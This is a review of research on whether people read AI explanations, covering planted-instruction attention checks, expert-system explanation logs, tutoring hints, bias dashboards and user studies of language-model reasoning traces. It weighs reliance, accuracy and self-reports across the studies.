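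Ratings can be of some use in predicting behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43). They also used its explanations more often in their decisions, but that correlation was only 0.26, so ratings accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in use. People who drew on the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. A designer who aims for high ratings of reliance could therefore favour a system whose users seldom check the evidence.

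## An instruction hidden in the explanation

Most of these laboratory experiments offered only indirect evidence of whether people had read the explanations. Researchers can check more directly with a *planted item*, an error or instruction that they put into an explanation to see whether readers notice it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) were comparing ways of presenting explanations, and they planted an instruction so that they could filter out careless participants. So many people missed it that the researchers set aside their original questions and used the data to explore when people pay attention to explanations.

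The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each of them predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. The stated purpose was to direct extra help to students likely to drop out. For each student, participants saw a table of facts, such as grades, family background and tuition debts, and made a prediction on their own. They then saw the AI's suggestion and predicted again. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

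The analysis covers 283 people in four groups. One group of 72 saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation. The other three saw feature importance in different formats: 74 people saw the influential table entries highlighted in red or green, 63 saw a bar chart, and 74 read a text ChatGPT wrote from the feature-importance figures. One of these texts is about 270 words long.

### Who missed the instruction

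Spillner and colleagues ran the study in two rounds and hid the instruction only in the second, where everyone saw either text or a bar chart. In one of the 15 tasks, the explanation told readers to choose the wrong option, against both the data and the AI's suggestion. The second round also had an ordinary attention check, a question at the end that told people which answer to pick. Of those who passed that check, 87 percent missed the hidden instruction.

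Judging by the group sizes, this figure is based on 137 people, about 18 of whom followed the instruction. Spillner and colleagues don't give separate rates for text and bar charts, so the instruction may have been easier to miss in one format than in the other.

The 18 had almost certainly read the instruction, because people hardly ever abandoned an answer that the AI agreed with (0.68 percent of cases). It is less certain that the other 119 missed it, since someone who read it might have taken it for a fault in the AI and kept the answer that the data supported. Silber's *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions* found that 61 percent of survey respondents who failed an attention check seemed to have done so deliberately. If the same share of the 119 deliberately ignored the instruction, about two-thirds of the 137 would have read it. That estimate is probably much too high,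 because most of Silber's respondents passed the check, so those who failed may have been unusually stubborn.

The hidden instruction was also an unfair test of diligence, because a participant could do the prediction task conscientiously without reading the explanation. Prolific's *Failed attention checks* says that people look for shortcuts and may skip whatever seems unnecessary, especially if they can answer correctly without it. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* says that a valid check should test whether people paid attention to the question, rather than to the instructions above it. The hidden instruction is still relevant to whether people read explanations.

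The choice of task matters more, because the instruction appeared in the easiest of the 15 tasks, where every participant had chosen correctly at first and the AI agreed with them. They had little need to look for the AI's reasons. The 87 percent therefore doesn't show how many people read an explanation when the AI disagrees with them. Spillner and colleagues also acknowledge that the instruction was too well hidden.

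### Quick decisions were not careless

In 44.8 percent of cases, participants made their final choice less than five seconds after seeing the AI's suggestion. Some of these quick decisions probably came from the group that had no explanation to read, since the median for all four groups was 5.9 seconds.

Quick participants did not do badly, contrary to what Spillner and colleagues expected. First choices made in under two seconds were right 65.4 percent of the time, almost the same as those that took more than 20 seconds (64.6 percent). Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.8 percent for those that took more than 20 seconds.

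Slow decisions could have been less accurate because more of them followed disagreements with the AI, even if reading explanations didn't make people less accurate. People decided faster when the AI agreed with them, and two judges who agree are more likely to be right. The participants were right 65.5 percent of the time alone, and the AI was right 73 percent of the time. If their errors were unrelated, about 84 percent of the answers they agreed on would be correct. After disagreements, only about 55 percent of final choices would be correct, given how often people switched to the AI's answer.

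Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 percent for their first choice to 72.3 percent for their final one. The increase was statistically significant, although the test treated each person's answers as independent. Spillner and colleagues take this as a sign that participants got useful information from the suggestions and the explanations. But the figures include the people who saw no explanation, and the researchers don't report the gain for each group. The AI's suggestions alone could account for the whole increase, particularly since participants were still slightly less accurate than the AI even with its help.

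### Agreement shortens reading

Spillner and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each factor multiplies the time people take to make their final choice when the other factors stay the same. The model also accounts for some people being slower than others and some students being harder to judge. In the baseline case, where a person sees no explanation and the AI disagrees with their first choice, the final choice takes about 4.0 seconds.

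| Factor | Multiplies the time by | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI agrees with the first choice | 0.54 | 0.48–0.62 |
| Highlighting | 1.9 | 1.4–2.6 |
| Bar chart | 3.2 | 2.1–4.9 |
| Text | 4.0 | 2.7–5.9 |

People who took longer over their first choice also took longer over their second, perhaps because they were less sure. Experience with AI and knowledge of student support made no significant difference.

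People decided faster when the AI agreed with them even if they had no explanation to read, so skipped reading can't account for the whole effect. Without an explanation, agreement cut the time from about 4 seconds to 2. With a text explanation, it cut the time from about 16 seconds to 9. The reduction was about five seconds larger with text, and much of that difference is probably because people skipped some of the reading.

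Even when the AI disagreed, people seem to have read only part of the text. At about 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a 270-word explanation takes more than a minute to read. Participants with a text explanation typically spent about 12 seconds longer than those without an explanation, enough to read about 50 words. Some participants took several minutes, so a minority may have read the whole explanation.

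Spillner and colleagues had hoped that explanations would help people notice when an AI relies on discriminatory reasons, but people who read only part of an explanation can miss them. In the 270-word text mentioned above, one such reason is that being male slightly lowers the student's chance of graduating. It appears after about 190 words on exams, fees, unemployment and the student's choice of university. Someone who stopped after 50 words would learn that the student had passed his exams but would miss the discriminatory reason.

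Agreement might also seem to save time because the AI tends to agree with people on easy cases. The model accounts for differences between cases, but an experiment that assigns agreement at random is better evidence. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people diagnosed eight imaginary patients from short descriptions. After each diagnosis, a recorded voice gave what was supposedly an AI's opinion, with two or three sentences of reasons. The researchers had written the recordings in advance and randomly chose whether the voice confirmed or contradicted each diagnosis.

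The final decision took an estimated 2.6 seconds after agreement and 4.7 seconds after disagreement. That ratio, 55 percent, is almost identical to the one in the student task. Timing started after the recording finished, so the difference reflects time spent deciding rather than listening. The result confirms that agreement speeds up decisions, but it doesn't show that agreement makes people skip explanations.

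Agreement from the voice also raised people's confidence by almost one point on a seven-point scale, while disagreement lowered it by only 0.09. This could be a problem when the person and the AI make the same mistake. In the student task, that would happen in about 9 percent of cases if their errors were unrelated, and more often if both found the same students hard to judge. A flaw in the explanation might be the only warning, but people are least likely to look for one when the AI agrees with them.

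Some clinicians say they would use explanations in this way. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026), 16 HIV care staff tried a mock-up of a system that predicts whether treatment will fail. One said they would open the explanation if the AI's prediction differed from their own, but said of cases where the two matched, "I don't know that I would click to have a better explanation." The researchers did not record whether the clinician behaved that way, but the comment fits the behaviour of the dermatologists whom Chanda and colleagues studied, who looked at images for longer when they disagreed with the AI.

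### What changed people's minds

When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants in the student task switched to its answer 42.9 percent of the time. Spillner and colleagues fitted a second model to these cases and found that people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to abandon it. The researchers suggest that these participants had become attached to their choice, though they may also have had better reasons for it. Time spent on the second choice did not significantly predict switching.

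Compared with no explanation, text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and bar charts by 4.9. Highlighting had no significant effect. Odds ratios can make an effect sound larger than it is. For a person without AI experience, the model's reference case, text raises the chance of switching from about 36 to 79 percent, roughly doubling it. The estimates are also imprecise, and the true odds ratio for text could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. Among people with AI experience, text multiplied the odds by only about 1.8.

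Switching improves a decision only if the AI is right. The table shows how often people switched in each case.

| Participants | Switched when the AI was right (percent) | Switched when the AI was wrong (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48 | 34 |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1 | 36.9 |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0 | 59.0 |

Text explanations persuaded people with no AI experience almost equally well whether the AI was right or wrong. Experienced people who read text were more discerning than inexperienced people, but no more so than participants as a whole. With bar charts, experienced people switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Spillner and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences for significance, and some of the groups are very small. Their percentages imply that only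 about a fifth of participants had no AI experience, so roughly 15 of those people would have read text.

The comparison between formats is also weakened by a change of AI system. The groups with highlighting and with no explanation took part in the first round, when the researchers scripted the AI's suggestions. The groups with text and bar charts took part in the second round, when the researchers used a real model, weakened to make it equally accurate. The two systems may have been wrong about different students, so some of the apparent effect of text and bar charts on switching may come from the change of system. This is less of a problem for the viewing times, since a long text takes longer to read than a few coloured cells.

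Other research suggests that written explanations make people follow an AI more often without making them better at judging when it is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted either someone's income or whether a student would pass a course. The explanations appeared word by word, and people could not answer until the text was complete, so they had less to gain by skipping it. Those who saw neutrally worded explanations followed the AI more often than those who saw only its predictions, but they were no more accurate. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones.

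Text changed many minds in the student task, even though few people noticed an instruction in the explanation. People may have read more when the AI disagreed with them, and only those cases counted as a change of mind. They may also have found a few convincing facts near the start and stopped reading. Spillner and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of an explanation can persuade people, much as a citation can make a claim more credible to someone who never opens the source. Their study can't separate these possibilities because it did not record which parts of the explanations people read. The researchers also asked participants about their trust in the AI but did not compare the answers with viewing times or changes of mind, so the study does not show whether people who said they trusted the AI read less of its explanations.

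## Explanations that open only on request

Spillner and colleagues had to use decision times to infer whether people read the explanations, because the explanations were already on the screen. An *on-demand explanation* stays hidden until the user asks for it, like the reasoning that some chatbots keep behind a button, so the system can record every request. A request shows that someone opened the explanation, but not that they read or understood it. The lack of a request is firmer evidence, because the content of an explanation can't influence someone who never opened it, though knowing that it was available might still have reassured them.

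### Expert systems that kept a log

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating infections, applied if-then rules. A doctor could type WHY or HOW to see the rules behind its questions and conclusions. Programs of this kind became known as expert systems or knowledge-based systems, and their designers came to assume that all of them needed explanations. Dhaliwal pointed out in *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems* (1993) that nobody had shown that users opened these explanations or benefited from them.

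Dhaliwal had 80 novices and experts make financial judgements using such a system. They opened explanations of conclusions it had already reached much more often than general explanations offered beforehand. They also preferred explanations of why or how the system had reached a conclusion to explanations of its overall strategy. Experts and novices opened similar proportions of the explanations, but chose different types.

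*The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, by Arnold, Herbert and colleagues, reports a similar division among 146 insolvency professionals. Junior staff made more use of definitions and of general explanations offered while they entered information. Partners and managers were more likely to open explanations of the system's recommendations. Counting how often people open explanations, without recording which type, could therefore make someone learning the subject look the same as someone checking the advice.

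Even people who want an explanation may not open it if it is hard to reach or unlikely to help. MYCIN's rules often recorded what to do but not the medical reasons. For example, its rule for giving the antibiotic carbenicillin with a second type of antibiotic did not mention that the two drugs work better together. In *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*, Mao tested whether people would look up such background knowledge if it were easier to reach. Twenty-six professionals and 29 accounting students analysed a company's finances using one of two systems with the same information, one with clickable links and the other with ordinary text.

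Computer logs showed that both professionals and students requested more background explanations when they could click on links, and the links also made decisions more accurate. People opened about 37 percent of the background explanations they reached through links while making a judgement, rather than while studying the subject in general. In *The Use of Explanations in Knowledge-Based Systems*, Mao and Benbasat (2000) analysed what people said as they worked with a financial system. They found that people asked for explanations when something in the output looked wrong and they could not make sense of it.

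*The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) cites Mao and Benbasat's view that people who request an explanation trade mental effort for an expected benefit. Gregor and Benbasat reach a similar conclusion in their research review, *Explanations from intelligent systems*. They recommend showing explanations automatically when this is unobtrusive, because people won't use explanations that take too much effort to get.

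In Dhaliwal's experiment, people who opened more explanations of the system's conclusions made more accurate judgements but did not rate usefulness any higher. Ratings were higher among people who opened more of the general explanations, though their judgements were no more accurate. A designer who relied on the ratings might have kept the less helpful kind. However, people chose how many explanations to open, so those who judged well may have been more careful to begin with.

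The same problem affects part of the evidence from insolvency professionals. Arnold and colleagues found that people followed the system's recommendations more often when explanations were available, which suggests that the explanations, or at least their availability, had some influence. Senior professionals who opened more explanations of the recommendations also followed those recommendations more closely. The explanations may have persuaded them, or those already inclined to agree may have been more willing to read on.

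Gregor, in *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving*, studied the question outside the laboratory, in an experiment with 41 users of a working personal financial planning system. Users opened more explanations when a problem required them to contribute to the solution instead of leaving it to the system. Those who opened more also performed better, though again this may be due to differences between the users as much as to the explanations.

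### Students who opened most of their explanations

A tutoring system provides the clearest counterexample to the idea that people generally neglect explanations. In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021) studied a program that teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, in which every choice must fit a set of rules, as in a sudoku. Students explore the algorithm through an interactive diagram. The program compares their behaviour with that of 110 earlier students and offers a hint when they behave like those who learned little. A student who keeps starting again might get a hint to use the reset button less.

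A button labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?" opens the first of six pages of explanation. One page shows how the program assigns a student to a group. Each group has a set of behavioural rules with weights, and the student's score for the group is

(total weight of the rules that match the student) / (total weight of all the group's rules).

In Conati and colleagues' example, the student scores 0.31 (432/1,383) for the lower-learning group and 0 (0/376) for the higher-learning group, so the program predicts that this student will learn little.

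Of the 30 students who received hints and could open explanations, 24 opened at least one. These 24 opened an explanation for three-quarters of their hints on average, and all of them opened their first by the second hint. Including the other six students lowers the average to about 60 percent.

They looked at the explanations for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint received, as measured by an eye tracker, but individual averages ranged from less than a second to 140 seconds. Students who enjoy effortful thinking looked for longer, and this trait accounted for about 28 percent of the variation. The first two pages, which explained why the student had received the hint, made up about two-thirds of all page openings. Nobody opened the page on how the program ranks its hints, and that page took the most clicks to reach.

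These students had good reasons to open the explanations. They had come to learn, the researchers had shown them how, and they received only 2.6 hints on average. An intensive-care doctor who receives alerts all day might open fewer than three-quarters of the explanations.

The 24 students also rated the explanations favourably, so on average their ratings matched their behaviour. The researchers did not give this questionnaire to the six students who had opened no explanations. A survey limited to people who chose to open an explanation tends to overstate its popularity among everyone who could have opened it.

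A similar problem affects the ratings of the hints themselves. The 24 students rated the hints as more helpful and trustworthy than did 17 students whose version of the program had no explanations. But Conati and colleagues left out of this comparison the six non-users, three of whom had not wanted the hints. The group of 17 may have included similar students, whose low ratings would have counted. Explanations may well have improved opinions of the hints, but probably by less than the comparison suggests.

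The explanations did not clearly improve learning. Students who opened them made 49 percent of the possible improvement from the pre-test to the post-test, compared with 45 percent for students without explanations. The groups were small, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

### Why some students left them closed

In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) repeated the experiment with students who seemed less likely to open explanations. They recruited only people who scored below the median for both enjoyment of effortful thinking and conscientiousness. Sixteen used the original version, with explanations on request. For another 20, the first page of the explanation appeared automatically beside each hint.

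Only seven of the 16 students with the original version opened an explanation, and only three went beyond the first page. The other nine gave their reasons:

| Reason for not opening an explanation | Students |
|---|---|
| Saw no need for one | 4 |
| Did not notice the button | 3 |
| Wanted to concentrate on the problem | 2 |

A log records all nine the same way, but they had not all made the same choice. The three who missed the button never decided against an explanation. The two who wanted to concentrate may have thought an explanation worthwhile, but not at that moment. The four who saw no need had to guess, since they couldn't know what an explanation contained without opening it. One non-user in the first study told Conati and colleagues that the hint had seemed useless and that the explanation had seemed unlikely to be any better.

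Students may also be able to act on a hint without knowing the reasons for it. In an earlier experiment with the same tutor, before it had explanations, students followed about 73 percent of its hints. An instruction to use a button less often is easy to understand and try.

Students read much more when the first page appeared automatically. They looked at explanations for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds for those who had to click. Fourteen of the 20 students in the automatic group also opened further pages themselves. The average in the first study was about 31 seconds, including the six non-users, so the automatic page brought these less willing students up to roughly the level of an ordinary group. But as the novelty wore off, time on the first page fell from between 5 and 40 seconds the first few times it appeared to no more than about 5 seconds from the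 fourth time on.

A reminder to keep reading had much less effect. Students who tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds saw a box explaining why it was worth reading and asking whether they were sure. Seven of the ten students who saw the box closed the explanation anyway. Four of those seven had already spent more than 27 seconds on an earlier explanation, and parts of the explanation stayed the same from hint to hint, so they may have had little left to read.

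Students who saw the first page automatically made about 70 percent of their possible improvement, compared with 20 percent for those who had to click. This difference is very large, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Part of it comes from how badly the second group did, since students in the first study who had no explanations had managed 45 percent. Across both groups, students who looked at explanations for longer also learned more (a correlation of 0.5). But the group with the automatic page both looked longer and learned more, which could produce such a correlation even if reading made no difference within either group. Among the students who had to click, the two who read the most learned very little.

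Students with the automatic page learned more but tended to rate the explanations as more distracting and confusing. The difference in ratings was not statistically significant, and the comparison was uneven because the other group's ratings came only from the seven students who had chosen to look.

### Opening an explanation to settle a doubt

The HIV clinician who expected to open an explanation only when the AI disagreed would use it to settle a doubt, but some of the others Wu and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations to help address the factors behind a patient's risk. One said that if homelessness accounted for part of the risk, a social worker could try to find the patient housing. A clinician with this purpose might open an explanation even when the prediction is unsurprising. All of these clinicians were describing what they expected to do.

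In Dhaliwal's records of actual use, people opened the fewest explanations when they agreed with the system very strongly or hardly at all, and more when their agreement was somewhere in between. This suggests that disagreement doesn't always lead people to open explanations. Someone who is slightly unsure has a reason to look further, but someone convinced the advice is wrong may dismiss it. The student who ignored the explanation because the hint seemed useless fits this pattern. If this pattern is common, people will often miss the system's reasons when they are confident but wrong and the system is right.

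In *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues studied 22 dentists and found that how long people keep an aid open is a poor measure of how much they value it. The dentists looked for tooth decay on X-rays, and on half of the images they could switch on an AI overlay that coloured suspected decay. The overlay showed what the AI had found but not why, so it was decision support rather than an explanation.

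All the dentists used the overlay, but they kept it on for an average of only about 24 percent of their viewing time; individual dentists ranged from 13 to 50 percent. On average, they first switched it on 44 percent of the way through an inspection. Castner and colleagues suggest that the dentists used the AI as a second reviewer, examining the X-ray themselves and then comparing their findings with the AI's. Someone who uses an overlay this way may need only a few seconds to see whether it has marked anything new. The timing varied widely, though, and some dentists switched the overlay on and off many times.

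People can also check an AI's answer without opening its explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a fact-checking experiment on how evidence and explanations help people check an AI's verdicts. Researchers who counted only opened explanations would miss anyone who went to the evidence instead, and could wrongly conclude that those people were careless.

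### When clicks don't track understanding

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared clicks with a test of understanding. The researchers built a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests job vacancies to different groups, such as older applicants or women. It uses four measures of fairness, one of which is the rate at which a group receives suggestions divided by the rate for the most favoured group. Users can hover over a score for a short definition, click on it for a detailed graph, or open a diagram of how applicants' characteristics relate to one another.

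Thirty-five human-resources employees and 35 job seekers used the dashboard to look for bias. Before and afterwards, they answered nine questions about how the dashboard worked, six in their own words. Afterwards they also rated their understanding. The median score on the questions was 39.6 percent before and 43.2 percent after.

People's activity on the dashboard predicted neither their test scores nor how well they thought they understood it. People who were already familiar with the subject thought they understood it better, but their confidence did not match their scores. With 70 participants, the study could have missed a weak link between clicks and understanding, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

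One likely reason is that both curiosity and confusion lead people to click. A curious user who has grasped the basics may open a graph to learn more, while a confused user may open the same graph several times because they can't make sense of it. Someone who understands the definition at once may not need the graph at all. Clicks can also be misleading, as the tutoring researchers saw in a pilot study of an "explain hint" button that let students say which explanations they would like. Nine students pressed it for 51 percent of their hints, but in 14 percent of their responses they said they wanted no explanation.

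Most of the dashboard's users correctly identified the group that the algorithm disadvantaged most, even though many did poorly on the test. Only the time they spent on the task significantly predicted success. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that people can spot a bias without understanding the measures that reveal it, and recommend that such tools check users' understanding before higher-stakes decisions.

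## People reading a language model's reasoning

Language models get more answers right when they first write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace. Developers introduced traces for this reason rather than to explain answers to users, but companies now show users some of that text. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary, while users of DeepSeek R1 can read the full trace. To check an answer by reading its trace, a user has to be able to find mistakes in the trace, and the trace has to contain whatever led the model to the answer.

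### Finding planted errors

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether people can find mistakes in a model's reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and kept only the problems it got right in every format. They then planted one error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 reasoning traces. Fifty people, recruited in university classes, each checked six versions of one problem, some with errors and some without. For each version, they marked the step they thought contained an error, or answered "No error" or "I cannot determine". At the end, they chose the format they had found most helpful for evaluating AI outputs.

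| Format | Votes for most helpful | False alarms on correct traces | Error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer with minimal working | 3 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Several traces and a majority vote | 0 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |
| Plan-and-Solve: a plan, then its execution | 13 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
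| Least-to-Most: a series of smaller questions | 11 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Buffer of Thoughts: a general template, then its application | 7 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |

Plan-and-Solve got the most votes (26 percent), but people located far fewer errors in it than in plain step-by-step text. Lim and colleagues conclude that preference poorly predicts how well people can check a trace. The counts only partly support this, because Plan-and-Solve led by just two votes, and Least-to-Most was as popular as plain step-by-step text and almost as good for locating errors. The false-alarm rates come from about 25 responses for most formats, so the difference between two false alarms and five could easily be chance.

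The gap between 95.5 and 57.1 percent is hard to explain by chance differences among readers. But each of those two formats had only six traces with errors, and the errors in the Plan-and-Solve traces may have been harder to locate. In every format, participants realised that something was wrong in more than 90 percent of the flawed traces. The percentages for locating errors leave out people who missed the error or couldn't say where it was. If they are included, participants located 88 percent of the errors in plain text, 73 percent in Least-to-Most and 50 percent in Plan-and-Solve.

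Participants' answers matched their performance better when Lim and colleagues asked specifically which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong. Thirteen people chose Least-to-Most and 10 chose plain text, the two formats in which participants had located the most errors. Only five chose Plan-and-Solve. A vote for the most helpful format overall may reflect other qualities, such as a clear layout. The results are group totals, so they don't show whether each person knew which format had helped them.

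The experiment measured how well people find errors when they are looking for them, not whether they would read a trace unprompted. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so a correct trace could help them spot the error in another. The traces averaged fewer than four steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes hundreds of steps, and sometimes more than a thousand, in its "thinking" mode.

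Longer traces are harder to check. People who tried to diagnose errors for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described the traces as too long, repetitive and poorly structured. Some started with the model's plan, while others went straight to key assumptions or looked for repetition as a sign of trouble. They also checked steps against web searches and their own knowledge. In *ReTrace* (2025), all four experts who tried visual displays of traces looked at an overview first, then opened only the details they chose.

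### Reasoning behind a button

In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 participants each asked a language model six factual questions and decided whether to accept its answers. The reasoning appeared with the answer for 23 people, after a short delay for 22, and only if they clicked a button for the other 23. Half of the reasoning texts contained a deliberate flaw.

The way the reasoning was shown made no significant difference to trust, confidence or acceptance. People accepted 89 percent of answers when the reasoning appeared immediately, 95 percent when it appeared late and 88 percent when it was available on request. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a difference of about ten points.

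Sun and colleagues report questionnaire answers but not button clicks or reading times, so the similar results don't show whether people with the button read as much of the reasoning as the others. The questionnaire after each answer also asked whether the reasoning was correct and consistent with the answer, which gave people a reason to open it that they would not have in everyday use.

Flawed reasoning reduced acceptance from 94 to 86 percent, so at least some people read and responded to it. But people who accepted an answer may still have noticed the flaw, so the 86 percent doesn't measure how often they missed it. In the example that Sun and colleagues published, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California, then says that the city is on the Atlantic and so can't be on the West Coast. A reader who notices the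 mistake but knows where Miami is should still accept the answer, and rejecting it because of the mistake would be a worse decision.

A single sentence about certainty changed how often people accepted the model's answers at least as much as the flaws did. People accepted 96 percent of answers when the reasoning ended with a statement that the model was confident, 91 percent when it ended without a statement about certainty, and 84 percent when it ended with an expression of doubt. Participants commented that they used the reasoning to check the model's logic. They may well have done so, but the sentence about certainty also influenced them, even though it contained no logic to check.

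Chatbot companies could count how often people open reasoning traces in everyday use. ChatGPT typically puts its reasoning in a drop-down element, but Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, left this design out to keep their experiment simple. Conversation records are a poor substitute for these counts. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they capture what users say next but leave most of their beliefs and later decisions unobserved. They wouldn't show that a user had opened a trace and read it if the user then closed the window without typing anything.

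### Reasoning that changes decisions

Traces can influence people even when they have good reason to overrule the AI. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. For each of 40 candidates, they made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. For the first 20, both the participants and the AI had ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

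| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the extra rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People who saw reasoning agreed with the AI more often, even when they had important information it lacked. They still benefited from the extra rating, but less than people who saw only the recommendation. Because the groups differed only in the reasoning they saw, this is good evidence that the reasoning influenced people's decisions, and not just that they followed the AI.

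It is less clear how much of the reasoning people read. Chen and colleagues displayed it word by word so that participants would read it, but the words appeared at 20 a second, about five times ordinary reading speed. The extensive version contained three lines of reasoning and the brief version only the first, so participants who stopped after the first would have read the same text in either group. This could explain why length made no difference. Just seeing a model reason may also have persuaded participants.

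More agreement is useful if people agree mainly when the AI is right. Palod and colleagues tested whether they do, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had enough schooling to follow the problems but usually not to solve them. The 125 participants, in five groups of 25, each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

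| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people shown full traces accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The one-sided arguments fit that conclusion better, since people shown them accepted more answers of both kinds. Only the arguments for and against clearly led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each figure comes from about 100 judgements, so most of these differences could be chance.

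Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants gave the best ratings to the one-sided arguments, even though a different model had written these after the answer already existed. They gave the worst ratings to the traces, but people who saw traces judged 60.4 percent of answers correctly, tied for the best result.

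Participants accepted answers more often when they rated the trace as helpful (86.7 percent, compared with 35.6 percent when they did not). Yet their judgements were less accurate when they found the trace helpful (55.8 against 66.7 percent). They rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided to accept its conclusion. The doctors who judged chest X-rays for Kayser and colleagues also rated explanations more highly when they themselves agreed with the AI.

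### More trust without better scores

Fernandes and colleagues examined whether traces help people judge their own performance. They gave 559 people a chatbot and ten logic problems in the style of American law school admission tests. They chose problems on which their AI models were right exactly half of the time. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw a full trace and then had to click a button to reveal the answer.

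| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

All three groups greatly overestimated how many problems they had solved. People with full traces overestimated the most because they solved fewer problems but gave almost the same estimates as people who saw only answers.

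The full traces may not have caused the lower scores. They came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other two groups used GPT-5. The two models had performed equally well on the ten problems, but participants could also ask follow-up questions, and GPT-5 may have answered them better. The groups also differed in whether the chatbot's answer was hidden, and some people may have settled on their own answer without revealing the chatbot's.

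The comparison between summaries and answers alone is easier to interpret because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust and made the chatbot seem more interesting and exciting, but did not improve scores. The groups were large enough that a benefit of more than about 0.25 problems out of ten is unlikely.

Participants rated the full traces 79 out of 100 for usefulness and the summaries 75. About 35 percent of the full-trace group said they had mainly taken the chatbot's answers or suggestions, and another 21 percent said they had reasoned independently and then compared their thinking with the trace. About 10 percent found the traces a burden, and one had asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

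These accounts are self-reported, and another result from the same experiment is a reason to treat them with caution. Participants also answered a questionnaire on how much they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they work with AI. Those who reported doing this more also tended to overestimate their scores more (a correlation of 0.18), and their confidence was slightly worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. The correlations are weak, but we would expect the opposite pattern if these people really were monitoring themselves more closely.

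The experiment did not record how much of each trace people read. Sessions lasted 43 minutes on average with answers alone, 51 with full traces and 59 with summaries. But people in the trace groups answered three extra questions after every problem, so the added time does not measure how much they read.

### Which steps matter

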